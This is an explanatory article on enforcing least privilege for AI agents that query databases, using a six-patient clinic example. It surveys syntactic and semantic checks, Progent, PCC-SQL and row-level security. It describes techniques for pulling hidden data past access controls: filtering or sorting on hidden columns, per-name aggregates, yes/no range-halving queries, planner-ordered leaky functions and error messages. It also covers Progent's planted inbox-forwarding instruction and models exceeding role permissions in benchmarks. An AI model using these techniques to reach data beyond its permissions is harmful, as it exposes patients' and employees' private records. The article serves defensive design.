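# Least privilege for AI agents: checking what a request reveals, not how it is written

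## What is a semantic check on an AI agent?

A semantic check tests what the answer to an AI agent's request would disclose about the data, regardless of how the agent wrote the request. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task, and agents now query databases that hold far more than their users may see. Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should get only the access its task needs. But an agent can stay within the tables and columns it is permitted to use and still learn, or pass on, something it should not. A semantic check is one way to prevent this. The idea comes from some fifty years of database research, nearly all of which predates the agents people now want to apply it to.

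In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with few permissions can do little harm when it goes wrong. They added that there are fewer programs to audit after a misuse, and they compared the rule to the military's "need-to-know". As an example of how authority might be divided, the paper describes an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the whole passenger list. A police request for the list then has to go to somebody senior enough to review it.

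That division works because the airline knows beforehand what each job involves, which nobody quite knows for an AI agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. A tool call is one request to outside software, such as a database query or an email. The paper notes that a phone app's developer writes fixed code for a fixed purpose, so the developer can list the permissions in advance and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has only a task in plain language, which the next message may change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but sets no limits that a machine could check.

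An agent works out its queries as it goes. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (*Supporting Our AI Overlords*, 2025) recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model tried to answer questions that needed data from two separate databases. The model made 12.67 queries per run on average, and used about seven of them to find out what the tables and columns held. o3 is an old model and the count will differ for newer ones, but no one could have approved those queries one by one before the run began. An agent also acts on the answers, for example by choosing its next query or putting a figure into an email.

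*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on managing agents, though not yet an enforceable regulation. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions to the minimum needed for its current task and changing them as the task changes. A person or program then has to decide whether a particular query falls within that minimum.

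### A clinic with six patients

Take a small clinic that keeps its records in a relational database, which is to say in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. The clinic's Patients table has five columns and six rows:

| id | name | ward | age | bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
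| 1 | Ana | East | 34 | 200 |
| 2 | Ben | East | 51 | 900 |
| 3 | Cho | East | 47 | 400 |
| 4 | Dia | West | 62 | 700 |
| 5 | Eli | West | 29 | 300 |
| 6 | Fay | West | 58 | 500 |

A second table, Appointments, lists the patients each doctor sees. Dr Rao sees Ana, Ben and Dia (patients 1, 2 and 4).

A query is a question to the database, usually written in a language called SQL. `SELECT name FROM Patients WHERE ward = 'East'` selects the name column of the Patients table, but only for rows that meet the condition after WHERE. The answer is Ana, Ben and Cho. An aggregate is a result, such as a count, total or average, that summarises many rows. For example, `SELECT SUM(bill) FROM Patients` adds the six bills together and returns 3,000.

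A view is a query with a name. Once an administrator has defined one, other people can query it as PostgreSQL's *Views* puts it, "like an ordinary table", and the administrator can grant somebody the view while withholding the table underneath. This makes views a convenient way to write down a policy, meaning a statement of what information a given user or agent may obtain. Dr Rao has an agent, and the clinic's policy is that the agent may see Rao's appointments and the full rows of Rao's patients. Two views say so in SQL, where the asterisk stands for "all columns":

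```
SELECT * FROM Appointments WHERE doctor = 'Rao'

SELECT * FROM Patients WHERE id IN
    (SELECT patient FROM Appointments WHERE doctor = 'Rao')
```

The policy does not allow the agent to learn anything about Cho, Eli or Fay, including that they are patients. Suppose the agent first reads Rao's appointments, so it knows it may ask about patients 1, 2 and 4.

### The form of a request and what it discloses

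Now suppose the clinic worries about other patients' bills and installs a rule that refuses any query containing the word `bill`. That is a syntactic check, a check on the form of a request: the tool, table, column or keyword it names. The agent can ask for patient 3 in two ways:

```
SELECT * FROM Patients WHERE id = 3

SELECT id, name, ward, age, bill FROM Patients WHERE id = 3
```

Both queries return Cho's full row, and their results would match whatever rows the table held. Yet the rule allows the first query, which reveals Cho's bill, and blocks the second. For patient 1, the rule makes the opposite mistake and blocks the written-out version, even though the policy lets Rao's agent see every column of Ana's row.

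A semantic check tests what a request's answer would disclose, so equivalent requests get the same verdict. Here it refuses both queries about Cho and approves both about Ana.

The clinic could close this gap by expanding the asterisk into column names before checking permissions, as real database systems do. But there are endless ways to write the same question in SQL. A rule that looks for `id = 3` misses `id > 2 AND id < 4`, which selects the same patient if ids are whole numbers. Syntactic checks are still common in systems that turn ordinary questions into SQL. According to *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026), existing policies in these systems consider whether a column appears in a query, not how the query uses it.

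*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) calls two queries equivalent if they return the same result on every database, not just on today's data. In the clinic, `WHERE age > 60` and `WHERE name = 'Dia'` both pick out only Dia now, but if the clinic admits a seventy-year-old man, the first will pick him out too. Queries that look similar may also return different results. The same paper cites an industrial study of more than 3,100 rewrites that language models had proposed for working queries, and roughly a third returned something different from the original. For some pairs, a computer can determine whether they are equivalent. *SeQLean* (2026) gives two queries about a shop's orders that list the same five conditions in a different order, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that they always return the same result.

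A check can have the same problem even if it never looks at the query's wording. A database often runs a faster equivalent of the query it receives. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, consider a rule that counts the entries in the record of how an answer was produced. The count is four for one query and three for an equivalent version that the database might run instead. With a limit of three, the verdict would depend on which version the database ran.

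### Two clinics that look the same to the agent

*Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sits between a web application and its database and blocks queries that break the policy. It checks what an answer would disclose by comparing pairs of imaginary databases. If two databases agree on everything the policy permits the agent to see, the agent's queries must return the same answers on both.

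Suppose a second clinic matches the first in every detail except that Cho's bill is 4,000 instead of 400. The permitted data is the same in both. A query for Cho's bill returns 400 in one clinic and 4,000 in the other, so the agent could tell from the answer which clinic it was dealing with, and the check refuses the query. A query for Ana's bill returns 200 in both clinics, and in any other clinic that matches the first on the permitted data, so the check approves it.

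The test also covers answers that don't include any patient's row, such as totals. The total of all bills is 3,000 in the real clinic and 6,600 in the imaginary one, so the agent may not have it. The total for Rao's own patients is 1,800 in both, so the agent may have that one. An empty answer can also fail the test. If the agent searches for a patient called Gus and finds no one, it learns that no doctor at the clinic has a patient by that name, and the policy does not allow it to know this about other doctors' patients.

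A query for everyone over 60 currently returns only Dia, whose row the agent may read in full, so a check that inspected the rows in the answer would allow it. The semantic check still rejects the query. The answer would be different if another doctor had a patient over 60, so the agent could infer from it that no other doctor does.

The checker can do this without looking up any secrets, because it reasons about possible databases rather than the contents of the real one. Blockaid's only information about the real database comes from the answers to earlier queries, but those answers can affect whether it allows a new one. If the agent had not read Rao's appointments first, Zhang and colleagues' test would block even the query for Ana's bill, because there are possible clinics in which Rao does not treat Ana, and two such clinics could have the same permitted data but different bills for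 her. Researchers have built several formal criteria on this test or something close to it. One of them, which Zhang and Mendelzon study in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, accepts a query if it has a complete rewriting in terms of the permitted views.

People who work on agents also use "semantic" for judgements about the meaning of words. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a system that selects an agent's permissions by their "semantic match" to the task, and other systems have a language model judge whether a request fits. Whether a request fits the task is a different question from what its answer discloses. Suppose Dr Rao asks the agent to look into odd bills on the East ward. A query for Cho's bill fits the task very well but breaks the policy. If Rao instead asks the agent to book a follow-up for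 Ben, a query for Ben's bill is irrelevant, but the policy permits it, so a semantic check allows it. Strictly, least privilege would rule out both queries. A semantic check can enforce a policy, but it cannot detect whether the policy permits more than the task requires.

### What the agent reads, infers and reveals

The discussion so far has been about the data the agent reads in the answers it receives. What it infers from those answers and what it reveals to other people are separate questions.

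Suppose the clinic widens the policy so that Rao's agent may also see the total billed on each ward. The total for East is 1,500. The agent subtracts Ana's 200 and Ben's 900, which leaves 400. If it knows from any source that Cho is the only other patient on the ward, it has Cho's bill, even though no answer contained that number. The semantic check allows this because the clinics where Cho owes 400 and 4,000 have different ward totals, so they no longer agree on everything permitted. The check has been applied correctly, and the mistake is in the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed this problem. They mention a user who asks a database for the average of numbers that he supposedly cannot read, and they saw no reason in principle to treat such indirect access differently from direct access. They concentrated on direct access because the machinery for the two is so different.

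An agent can also work out a hidden value by asking yes-or-no questions. In *FactGate*, Wu (2026) presents a gateway that limits how many distinct facts an agent can draw from a database over a whole task, and states explicitly that the limit does not bound inference. An agent that keeps halving the range can recover a 64-bit number in 64 questions. If Cho's bill is a whole number below 1,024, ten questions of the form "is it above 511?" are enough. Under the clinic's original policy, a semantic check would refuse the first question, because the answer could differ between two clinics that look the same to Rao's agent. Similarly, the airline's reservation clerk cannot print the passenger list, but he can find out whether a booking exists under any name by trying to cancel it.

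What the agent reveals depends on where the data go next. Rao's agent may read that Ben owes 900, but that permission does not by itself let it email the figure to Ben's employer. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Blockaid cannot track what an application does with its data, so Zhang and colleagues assume that whatever the application fetches will reach the logged-in user. That assumption is sensible for a web page with one reader, but an agent with an email tool could send the data to any address.

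Saltzer and Schroeder called control of this kind "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but should not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They found few computer systems that attempted it, and none that did it completely. One of the few, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read while producing a file, and gave the file the highest of those classifications. This method is safe, but it can classify a file more highly than its contents require. If Rao's agent looked up Ben's bill while drafting a referral letter, the letter would carry the bill's classification even if it never mentioned money.

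## Why are permissions on tools, tables and columns not enough?

Permissions on tools, tables and columns control what an AI agent's request may name, but the answer can depend on data the agent never asked to see. Developers in 2026 still usually restrict agents this way, with good reason. A computer can check a list of permitted tools instantly, with the same result every time, and anyone can read the list to see what the agent may do. Tracking everything a program reads, as ADEPT did, is hard to add to existing software. Permissions are enough for many actions, such as deleting a file or sending money, but they work less well when the agent asks a question.

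### Rules on tools and their arguments

The simplest restriction is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may call. A company might give its agent the tool that reads a calendar and withhold the one that changes it. There are many tools to choose from, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software.

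Online services often use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. Its permissions, called scopes, tend to cover a whole kind of operation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that an agent asked to send Bob $100 receives permission to make transfers in general. Rules on an agent's individual web requests can be narrower. In an example from Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents*, an agent that picks out urgent emails should be able to list and read messages but not delete or answer them. These rules protect the inbox from damage, but the agent can still read every message in it.

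*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks the arguments of each call as well as the name of the tool. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which calls for a summary of recent messages on the user's own Slack account. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Progent's rules allow Slack messages only to that account. No rule allows sending email, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the agent can't forward the inbox.

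A language model writes these rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A planted instruction could mislead that model too. Progent compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the tests, 6% of the changes needed approval.

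With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many of the users' own tasks as without Progent. Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every change, to imitate a careless user. Checking the form of a call works well here because the harm lies in the action. For example, a call to send an email contains the address, which determines whether the email goes to a stranger.

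The same rules do little to limit what the agent learns or writes. The Slack rule fixes the recipient of a message but not its text. For the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues let the agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and exclude attacks that affect only the text of an agent's replies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses Progent, adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write them.

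### A database tool that could only read

A tool that runs SQL is harder to restrict in this way because its argument is a small program. Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* describes a software consultancy that gave its in-house assistant, Ocean, such a tool. Employees asked Ocean about staffing and projects, and it wrote queries to find the answers. The tool accepted any single SELECT and rejected commands that would change data.

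Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean exposed them. Nobody was sure, so the developers tested it on demonstration data, asking for all active review assignments with their written feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything, along with a column of reviewers' names, which they had not requested.

Ocean had permission to use the SQL tool, and its query stayed within the tool's limits. No attacker or planted instruction was involved. The application already had rules about who could see which review, but the tool bypassed them and ran with the application's own access to the database. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has more authority than the person it works for and uses it on that person's behalf.

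Evil Martians kept the SQL tool because employees asked questions nobody had predicted. A program now parses each query to find every table it uses, and the query runs only if the employee may see every row and column of those tables. For other tables, Ocean has to use a narrower tool that returns only listed columns and only the rows the employee may see. When the developers repeated the test, they got the assignments without the feedback or scores.

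For a while, Ocean was also too cautious. When someone asked for all reviews happening in the company, it replied that it had no tool for that. The developers fixed this by explaining in its prompt that "all" meant all the rows the user was allowed to see. The access rules stayed in ordinary code, so the model could not change them by misreading an instruction.

The rule for raw SQL is a syntactic check that looks only at which tables a query names. It is also sound, meaning that it never approves a forbidden request, because no query can disclose anything forbidden from a table the user may see in full. It may still refuse some harmless requests, since a single private column blocks ordinary queries on the whole table. The developers had tried a more elaborate design that generated lookup tools from the access rules, but they deleted most of it because it would have been harder for people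 to check than the rules themselves.

### What a list of columns lets through

A finer rule lists the columns that a query may return. Suppose the clinic's front desk has its own agent, which may see every patient's id, name, ward and age, but no bills. A program parses each query and checks that its output contains only those four columns. The agent then asks for the names of patients whose bill exceeds 800:

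```
SELECT name FROM Patients WHERE bill > 800
```

The query returns Ben, and the check approves it because `name` is the only column in the output. But the front desk now knows that Ben owes more than 800 and that nobody else does. A semantic check would refuse the query because its answer depends on data outside the four permitted columns. If Cho's bill were 4,000 instead of 400, those columns would be the same, but the answer would include Cho.

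Sorting has a similar effect. `SELECT name FROM Patients ORDER BY bill` returns Ana, Eli, Cho, Fay, Dia and Ben, which ranks all six patients by what they owe without printing any amounts.

Commercial databases have features with the same gap, and their makers document it. Snowflake, a cloud database, lets an administrator stop a column from appearing in results. According to Snowflake's *CREATE PROJECTION POLICY*, the block "affects only columns that appear in the final results table". Microsoft's SQL Server can mask a column so users see a disguised version of each value, but Microsoft warns that people may still infer the masked values by filtering on them. *Dynamic data masking*, in the product's documentation, recommends combining masking with other protections, such as filters on rows, because masking is not meant to stop someone who runs exhaustive queries.

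The clinic could instead reject any query that mentions `bill` anywhere, after expanding the asterisk into column names. This rule is sound for the front desk, because an answer that does not use the bill column cannot change when a bill does. But it also blocks harmless queries. `SELECT COUNT(bill) FROM Patients` counts the patients who have a bill. If the database requires a bill for every patient, the answer is the total number of patients, which the front desk can already get by counting names. Similarly, if the clinic publishes its average bill and the policy lets the front desk have that figure, the rule still blocks `SELECT AVG(bill) FROM Patients`, which would return only the published average of 500.

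### Permissions that depend on how a query uses a column

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* tries to avoid both errors by looking at the role a column plays in the query. Its system, PCC-SQL, gives each column one of four policies:

| Policy | Output, grouping or sorting | Matching rows between tables | Filtering | Inside a count, total or average |
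|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

PCC-SQL enforces the policy while a language model writes the query one token, or word fragment, at a time. Whenever a column name comes next, PCC-SQL uses the text so far to work out which part of the query the model is writing, and prevents the model from choosing any column the policy forbids there. If this leaves no columns to choose from, the system refuses the question.

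Three open models that used PCC-SQL never broke the policy in tests on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the policy only in its prompt, broke it on 20.4% of the questions in a benchmark based on Spider, a public collection of database questions, each with a reference SQL query. Queries that obey the policy can still be wrong. The smaller of two Qwen models got the right result for 47.2% of the questions that the policy allowed when it used PCC-SQL, compared with 58.8% without the restriction. PCC-SQL also needs control over the model's choice of tokens, so the researchers could not apply it to Claude.

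The four policies allowed 66.2% of the reference queries in the Spider benchmark. When the researchers could only permit a column everywhere or ban it everywhere, the figure fell to 36.8%. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, it fell from 53.7% to 11.9%. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the policies partly by looking at how the reference queries used each column.

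For the clinic, none of the four policies is right. If `bill` is ConditionOnly, the agent can still ask who owes more than 800. If it is Hidden, the clinic is back to a complete ban. AggregateOnly blocks the filter and allows the average of all bills, but it also allows this:

```
SELECT name, AVG(bill) FROM Patients GROUP BY name
```

The query computes the average bill for each patient name. All six patients in the clinic have different names, so each "average" is one patient's bill, and the result reveals all six. The paper limits its guarantee to how a single query uses columns and leaves inference from several queries as a separate problem, but this disclosure takes only one query. The paper's 0% leakage rate therefore means that no query broke the rules on column use. A query that followed those rules could still have disclosed a protected value.

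### Language models as permission checkers

A developer could also give a language model the policy and let it decide which requests to allow. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took the questions in Spider and BIRD and created four roles for each database, from full access down to a few non-sensitive tables. A program then labelled each question as allowed or forbidden for each role by comparing the tables and columns needed to answer it with those the role could see.

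The study tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one arrangement, a model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. In the other, it wrote the query without seeing the policy, and GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the user was allowed to run it. The decisions were scored with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model allows forbidden requests or refuses permitted ones.

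The separate check helped every model when the prompt contained no worked examples. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 and Mistral-7B's from 0.60 to 0.87. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.85 and Mistral-7B's from 0.55 to 0.82. But much of the gain for the smaller models seems to have come from having GPT-4o-mini do the checking. When LLaMA 3.1 checked its own queries on Spider, it scored 0.66, below the 0.71 it got by deciding directly.

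Longer policies caused more mistakes. The two-step system with GPT-4o-mini for both steps had an F1 score of 0.90 on BIRD policies that averaged about 2,700 characters, and 0.69 on policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of queries it wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%, but the fall in F1 is better evidence, because the 33% is hard to reconcile with the 97% recall they give for the same test. If recall measures the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, as their definitions imply, only about 3% of those requests got through.

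Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway, an error that an ordinary access check would never make. Extra training raised its score on Spider to 0.93, but the trained model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on.

Fei, Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test with more realistic roles in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026). A language model invented job roles and permissions to suit each of 53 databases. Four people with expertise in databases and access control reviewed them, and each set of roles needed approval from three of the four. Combining the roles with questions from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which also includes requests to change data, gave 21,502 cases. A program labelled each case by parsing the reference query and checking every table, column and operation it used against the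 role's permissions.

Thirteen models received the policy in their prompts. The table gives the violation rate for five of them, as a percentage of all cases tested. A violation means the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or wrote one that exceeded the role's permissions. The last column shows how often the model refused a request it should have answered.

| Model | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench | Wrong refusals, LiveSQLBench |
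|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 | 3.8 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 0.3 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Violations also don't always leak data. In nearly two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD, the model should have refused but instead answered a different question using only permitted columns. This misleads the user but shows them nothing forbidden. A database with its own access rules would also still reject a query that named a forbidden column. Fei and colleagues want such rules to stay in place, and their benchmark tests how well a model follows permissions before the database checks its query.

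Describing only the permitted tables and columns to GPT-5-mini, so that it would not know what else existed, raised its violation rate on BIRD from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model answered more questions with whatever columns it could see, and it guessed the names of real, hidden columns about twice as often as it had used forbidden ones before. Extra training cut the violation rate of Qwen2.5-14B on Spider from 36.9% to 4.3%, but the model then wrongly refused 19.9% of all cases, up from 0.5%.

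A model with a perfect score in either study would only have matched the results of a column check, which a parser can produce faster and without the model's errors. Under the studies' labels, any use of a forbidden column is a violation, so the front desk's search for bills over 800 and the average bill that the clinic publishes would both be violations.

Fei and colleagues leave indirect leakage to future work. Their example is a user who is not allowed to see salaries but can work out salary ranges from two permitted columns, hourly wages and hours worked. A semantic check would not prevent this either, because the policy permits both columns. As with the clinic's ward totals, the mistake is in the policy, and to fix it the company would have to withhold one of the columns.

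## How does query rewriting limit what is read?

Query rewriting changes an AI agent's query before it runs, so the answer draws only on data the agent's user may see. A column check can only allow or refuse a query, whereas rewriting lets the agent ask about the whole Patients table and get back the part the policy permits. The idea is more than fifty years old, and the big commercial databases now use it to control access to individual rows. Its weakness is that, while running a query, the database may handle data that the answer will leave out.

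### Attaching the policy to the query

Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong proposed the method in 1974 for INGRES, an early relational database, and called it query modification. Suppose Dr Rao's agent asks for the bills on the East ward:

```
SELECT name, bill FROM Patients WHERE ward = 'East'
```

The policy lets the agent see the rows of Rao's patients, so the database adds that condition:

```
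SELECT name, bill FROM Patients
WHERE (ward = 'East')
  AND id IN (SELECT patient FROM Appointments WHERE doctor = 'Rao')
```

The original query would return Ana, Ben and Cho. The rewritten query returns only Ana and Ben, with their bills of 200 and 900. The brackets around the agent's own condition ensure that the added condition applies to all of it. Without them, if the agent had asked for `ward = 'East' OR age > 60`, SQL would apply the added condition only to the part after OR and would return Cho's row.

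The wording of the request makes no difference. `id = 3` and `id > 2 AND id < 4` both return nothing once the database has added the condition. A search for Gus also returns nothing, whether or not another doctor has a patient with that name. The rewritten query therefore gives the same answer in any two clinics with the same permitted data, and no checker has to decide whether to allow it. But the agent gets the answer to a different question. If it asks for the average bill, it gets 600, the average for Rao's patients, when the clinic's average is 500.

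*Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) describes the original algorithm. The database stores a list of permissions for each user, each naming some columns and a condition. When a query arrives, the database collects every column it uses, including those that appear only in its conditions. It finds the permissions that cover all of these columns and adds their conditions to the query. If one permission names all the columns of another plus some extra ones, the database ignores the one with more columns. A search for the names of patients who owe more than 800 uses both the name and bill columns, so permission to see names is not enough to run it. Snowflake's projection policies lack this protection because they apply only to a query's output.

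Under this algorithm, an extra permission can reduce what a user sees, because a row must meet all the conditions that the database adds. In Byun's example, an employee called Jones may see the manager of anyone except Baker, and may also see the managers and salaries of people who earn more than their managers. When Jones asks who Adam's manager is, both permissions apply, so Jones gets an answer only if Adam earns more than his manager. With only the first permission, Jones would have got the answer regardless of Adam's salary. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, PostgreSQL normally avoids this by requiring a row to satisfy only one of the policies that apply, though an administrator can mark a policy as one that every row must satisfy.

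### Row filters and masked cells

Oracle's Virtual Private Database descends directly from query modification. As Byun describes it, an administrator writes a function and attaches it to a table. When someone queries the table, the function returns a condition as text, and Oracle adds it to the query. The function might return no condition for an administrator and `owner = USER` for everyone else.

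In PostgreSQL, the clinic could write one policy for all its doctors:

```
CREATE POLICY own_patients ON Patients FOR SELECT
  USING (id IN (SELECT patient FROM Appointments
                WHERE doctor = current_user))
```

Here `current_user` stands for the account that sent the query. If an administrator turns on row security for a table but writes no policy, PostgreSQL hides every row. SQL Server has similar filters, and Microsoft's *Row-level security* describes them as functionally equivalent to an added WHERE clause. One suggested use is to let a hospital's nurses see only their own patients' rows.

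A row filter is too blunt if the user may see only part of a row. Suppose the clinic decides that Rao's agent may see every patient's name, but only the bills of Rao's patients. The database can then replace the other bills with NULL, the SQL marker for a missing value:

```
SELECT name,
       CASE WHEN id IN (SELECT patient FROM Appointments
                        WHERE doctor = 'Rao')
            THEN bill END AS bill
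FROM Patients
```

This returns all six names, with bills for Ana, Ben and Dia only. LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues used the method in *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (2004) to hide individual cells according to a privacy policy. The database has to mask the values before it applies the agent's conditions. Otherwise a search for bills over 450 would still return Fay's name, with the amount left blank.

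Some rules depend on which columns a query combines. *Qapla* (Mehta, Elnikety and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company where any employee may list everyone's names or everyone's ages. Employees may see their own name and age together, but only the human resources department may see other people's. The paper's program, also called Qapla, sits between an application and its database and stores policies for sets of columns. It replaces each table in a query with a subquery that returns only the permitted rows, and it refuses any query that no policy covers.

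Qapla also has policies for aggregates. The clinic could allow average bills by ward but not by name, which would block the query that revealed all six bills under PCC-SQL's AggregateOnly setting. The average for a ward with a single patient would still reveal that patient's bill, and Mehta and colleagues leave it to the policy's writer to prevent this.

By default, Qapla leaves out a row if the query uses any value in it that the user is not allowed to see. It can mask the value instead, but then the user learns that the row exists. Masking also made some queries on the MySQL database take up to a hundred times as long. Mehta and colleagues tried the default on HotCRP, a system that academic conferences use to review papers. They needed 30 policies for its 22 tables and 215 columns. They also had to change about 150 lines of HotCRP's code, because it fetched data the user was not allowed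 to see and removed it afterwards.

### The database has to know who is asking

A filter for Rao's patients works only if the database can identify the query as coming from Rao's agent. Many applications connect to their database through one shared account with broad access. If every doctor's agent at the clinic connected this way, `current_user` would be the same for all of them. If the shared account also owned the tables, PostgreSQL would normally skip their row policies.

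Qapla relies on the application to name the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a bug could make the application name the wrong one, and they suggest that users log in to Qapla directly. An agent adds another risk if the language model fills in the user's name in each request, because an instruction planted in an email could make it put in someone else's. The name needs to come from the login, through software that the model cannot influence.

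Oracle (2026) takes this approach in Deep Data Security, a product for agents. According to Oracle's technical brief, a company's login system issues a token with the user's identity and roles. Oracle's connection software passes the token to the database with every SQL statement, and the database checks the token before applying the policy. Administrators write the policy as "data grants", which state who may read or change which rows, columns or single cells. The database rewrites each statement to reach only what the grants allow, and returns NULL for masked values.

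In one of Oracle's examples, a manager called Marvin may change his own phone number and the salaries of his two direct reports, but not his own salary or their phone numbers. An application can query the database to find out which of these changes Marvin may make, so it does not need its own copy of the rules. It can also check whether a NULL is a masked value or missing data.

An agent can work with the user's permissions, its own, or both. Oracle describes a sales representative whose agent combines customer records from the representative's territory with pricing rules that only the agent may read. The filter controls what this agent reads, but it cannot stop the agent from repeating a pricing rule to the representative. For sensitive calculations, a trusted procedure can briefly use wider permissions, such as to add up sales without showing the individual records. Oracle says that SQL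 written by the agent can be kept from triggering these wider permissions.

Oracle also suggests that a company can exempt its older applications at first and apply the new rules only to agents. That would make the product easier to adopt, but the older applications would keep their broad access. The brief describes what Oracle intends the product to do but gives no test results to show how well it works.

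### A correct query can leak while it runs

Even when the database knows the user and adds the right condition, hidden data can escape before the query finishes. An SQL query describes the result it wants but not the order of the steps. A part of the database called the planner chooses the order, and it normally picks the one it expects to be fastest. Suppose Rao's agent can define its own functions, and it writes one called `peek` that prints whatever it receives and then returns true:

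```
SELECT name FROM Patients WHERE peek(name, bill)
```

The database adds the condition about Rao's appointments. But looking up appointments may take longer than running `peek`, so the planner may run `peek` first, on all six rows. The result correctly contains only Ana, Ben and Dia, but `peek` has already printed what Cho, Eli and Fay owe.

Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan studied this kind of leak in *Redundancy and information leakage in fine-grained access control* (2006). Their later patent, *Fine-grained access control in a database by preventing information leakage* (2010), gives an example in which a function prints or saves every salary in a table. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* gives a similar example, in which a function prints private phone numbers that a view is meant to hide. The function's definition sets its estimated compute extremely low, so the planner schedules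 it to run first.

Error messages can leak data too, and for these the agent does not need a function of its own. On some systems, this query fails if Cho owes exactly 400, even though Cho's row is hidden:

```
SELECT 1/(bill - 400) FROM Patients WHERE name = 'Cho'
```

Microsoft warns that a user can discover a colleague's salary in SQL Server this way. *Membrane* (Paduroiu, Wi and colleagues, 2024) shows a more flexible query that divides by zero if any hidden row meets a condition the user chooses. An agent could use it to find Cho's bill by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts. Some error messages reveal a value directly. For example, most of PostgreSQL's type-conversion functions quote the value they could not convert.

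An agent could cause such an error by accident while calculating a ratio. Agents usually receive the full error message to help them correct the query, so the hidden value may end up in the model's context.

Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using Row-Level Security* (2016) states that row-level security is intended for cases where an application controls which queries a user can run. Microsoft's *Implement Row Level security* advises limiting users' ability to run unplanned queries. An agent that writes its own SQL runs mostly unplanned queries, so a company that relies on row-level security filters for such an agent is going against Microsoft's advice.

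### Running the filter first

The usual remedy is to finish filtering before running anything that could reveal its input. Kabra and colleagues patented a method that treats a function or operator as unsafe if it could disclose a value, directly or through an error. The planner may run an unsafe function or operator only on rows that the user is allowed to see, and it looks for the fastest plan within that limit. The method also saves some time by dropping the added condition when the user's query already contains it. If Rao's agent had asked only for Rao's patients, the database would not need to check them twice.

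PostgreSQL's row security policies work in a similar way. PostgreSQL tests each row against the policy before it applies the user's conditions, so the division by zero could not reveal Cho's bill. For an ordinary view, the administrator has to request this order with the `security_barrier` option, which is off by default because it can make queries much slower.

PostgreSQL makes an exception for functions marked as leakproof, which reveal nothing about their inputs except through the result. Many equality tests qualify, so PostgreSQL can safely run them first. Division does not qualify, because it can fail. EnterpriseDB's *How do PostgreSQL security_barrier views work?* notes that only a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, can mark a function as leakproof. Without this restriction, the agent could mark `peek` as leakproof itself.

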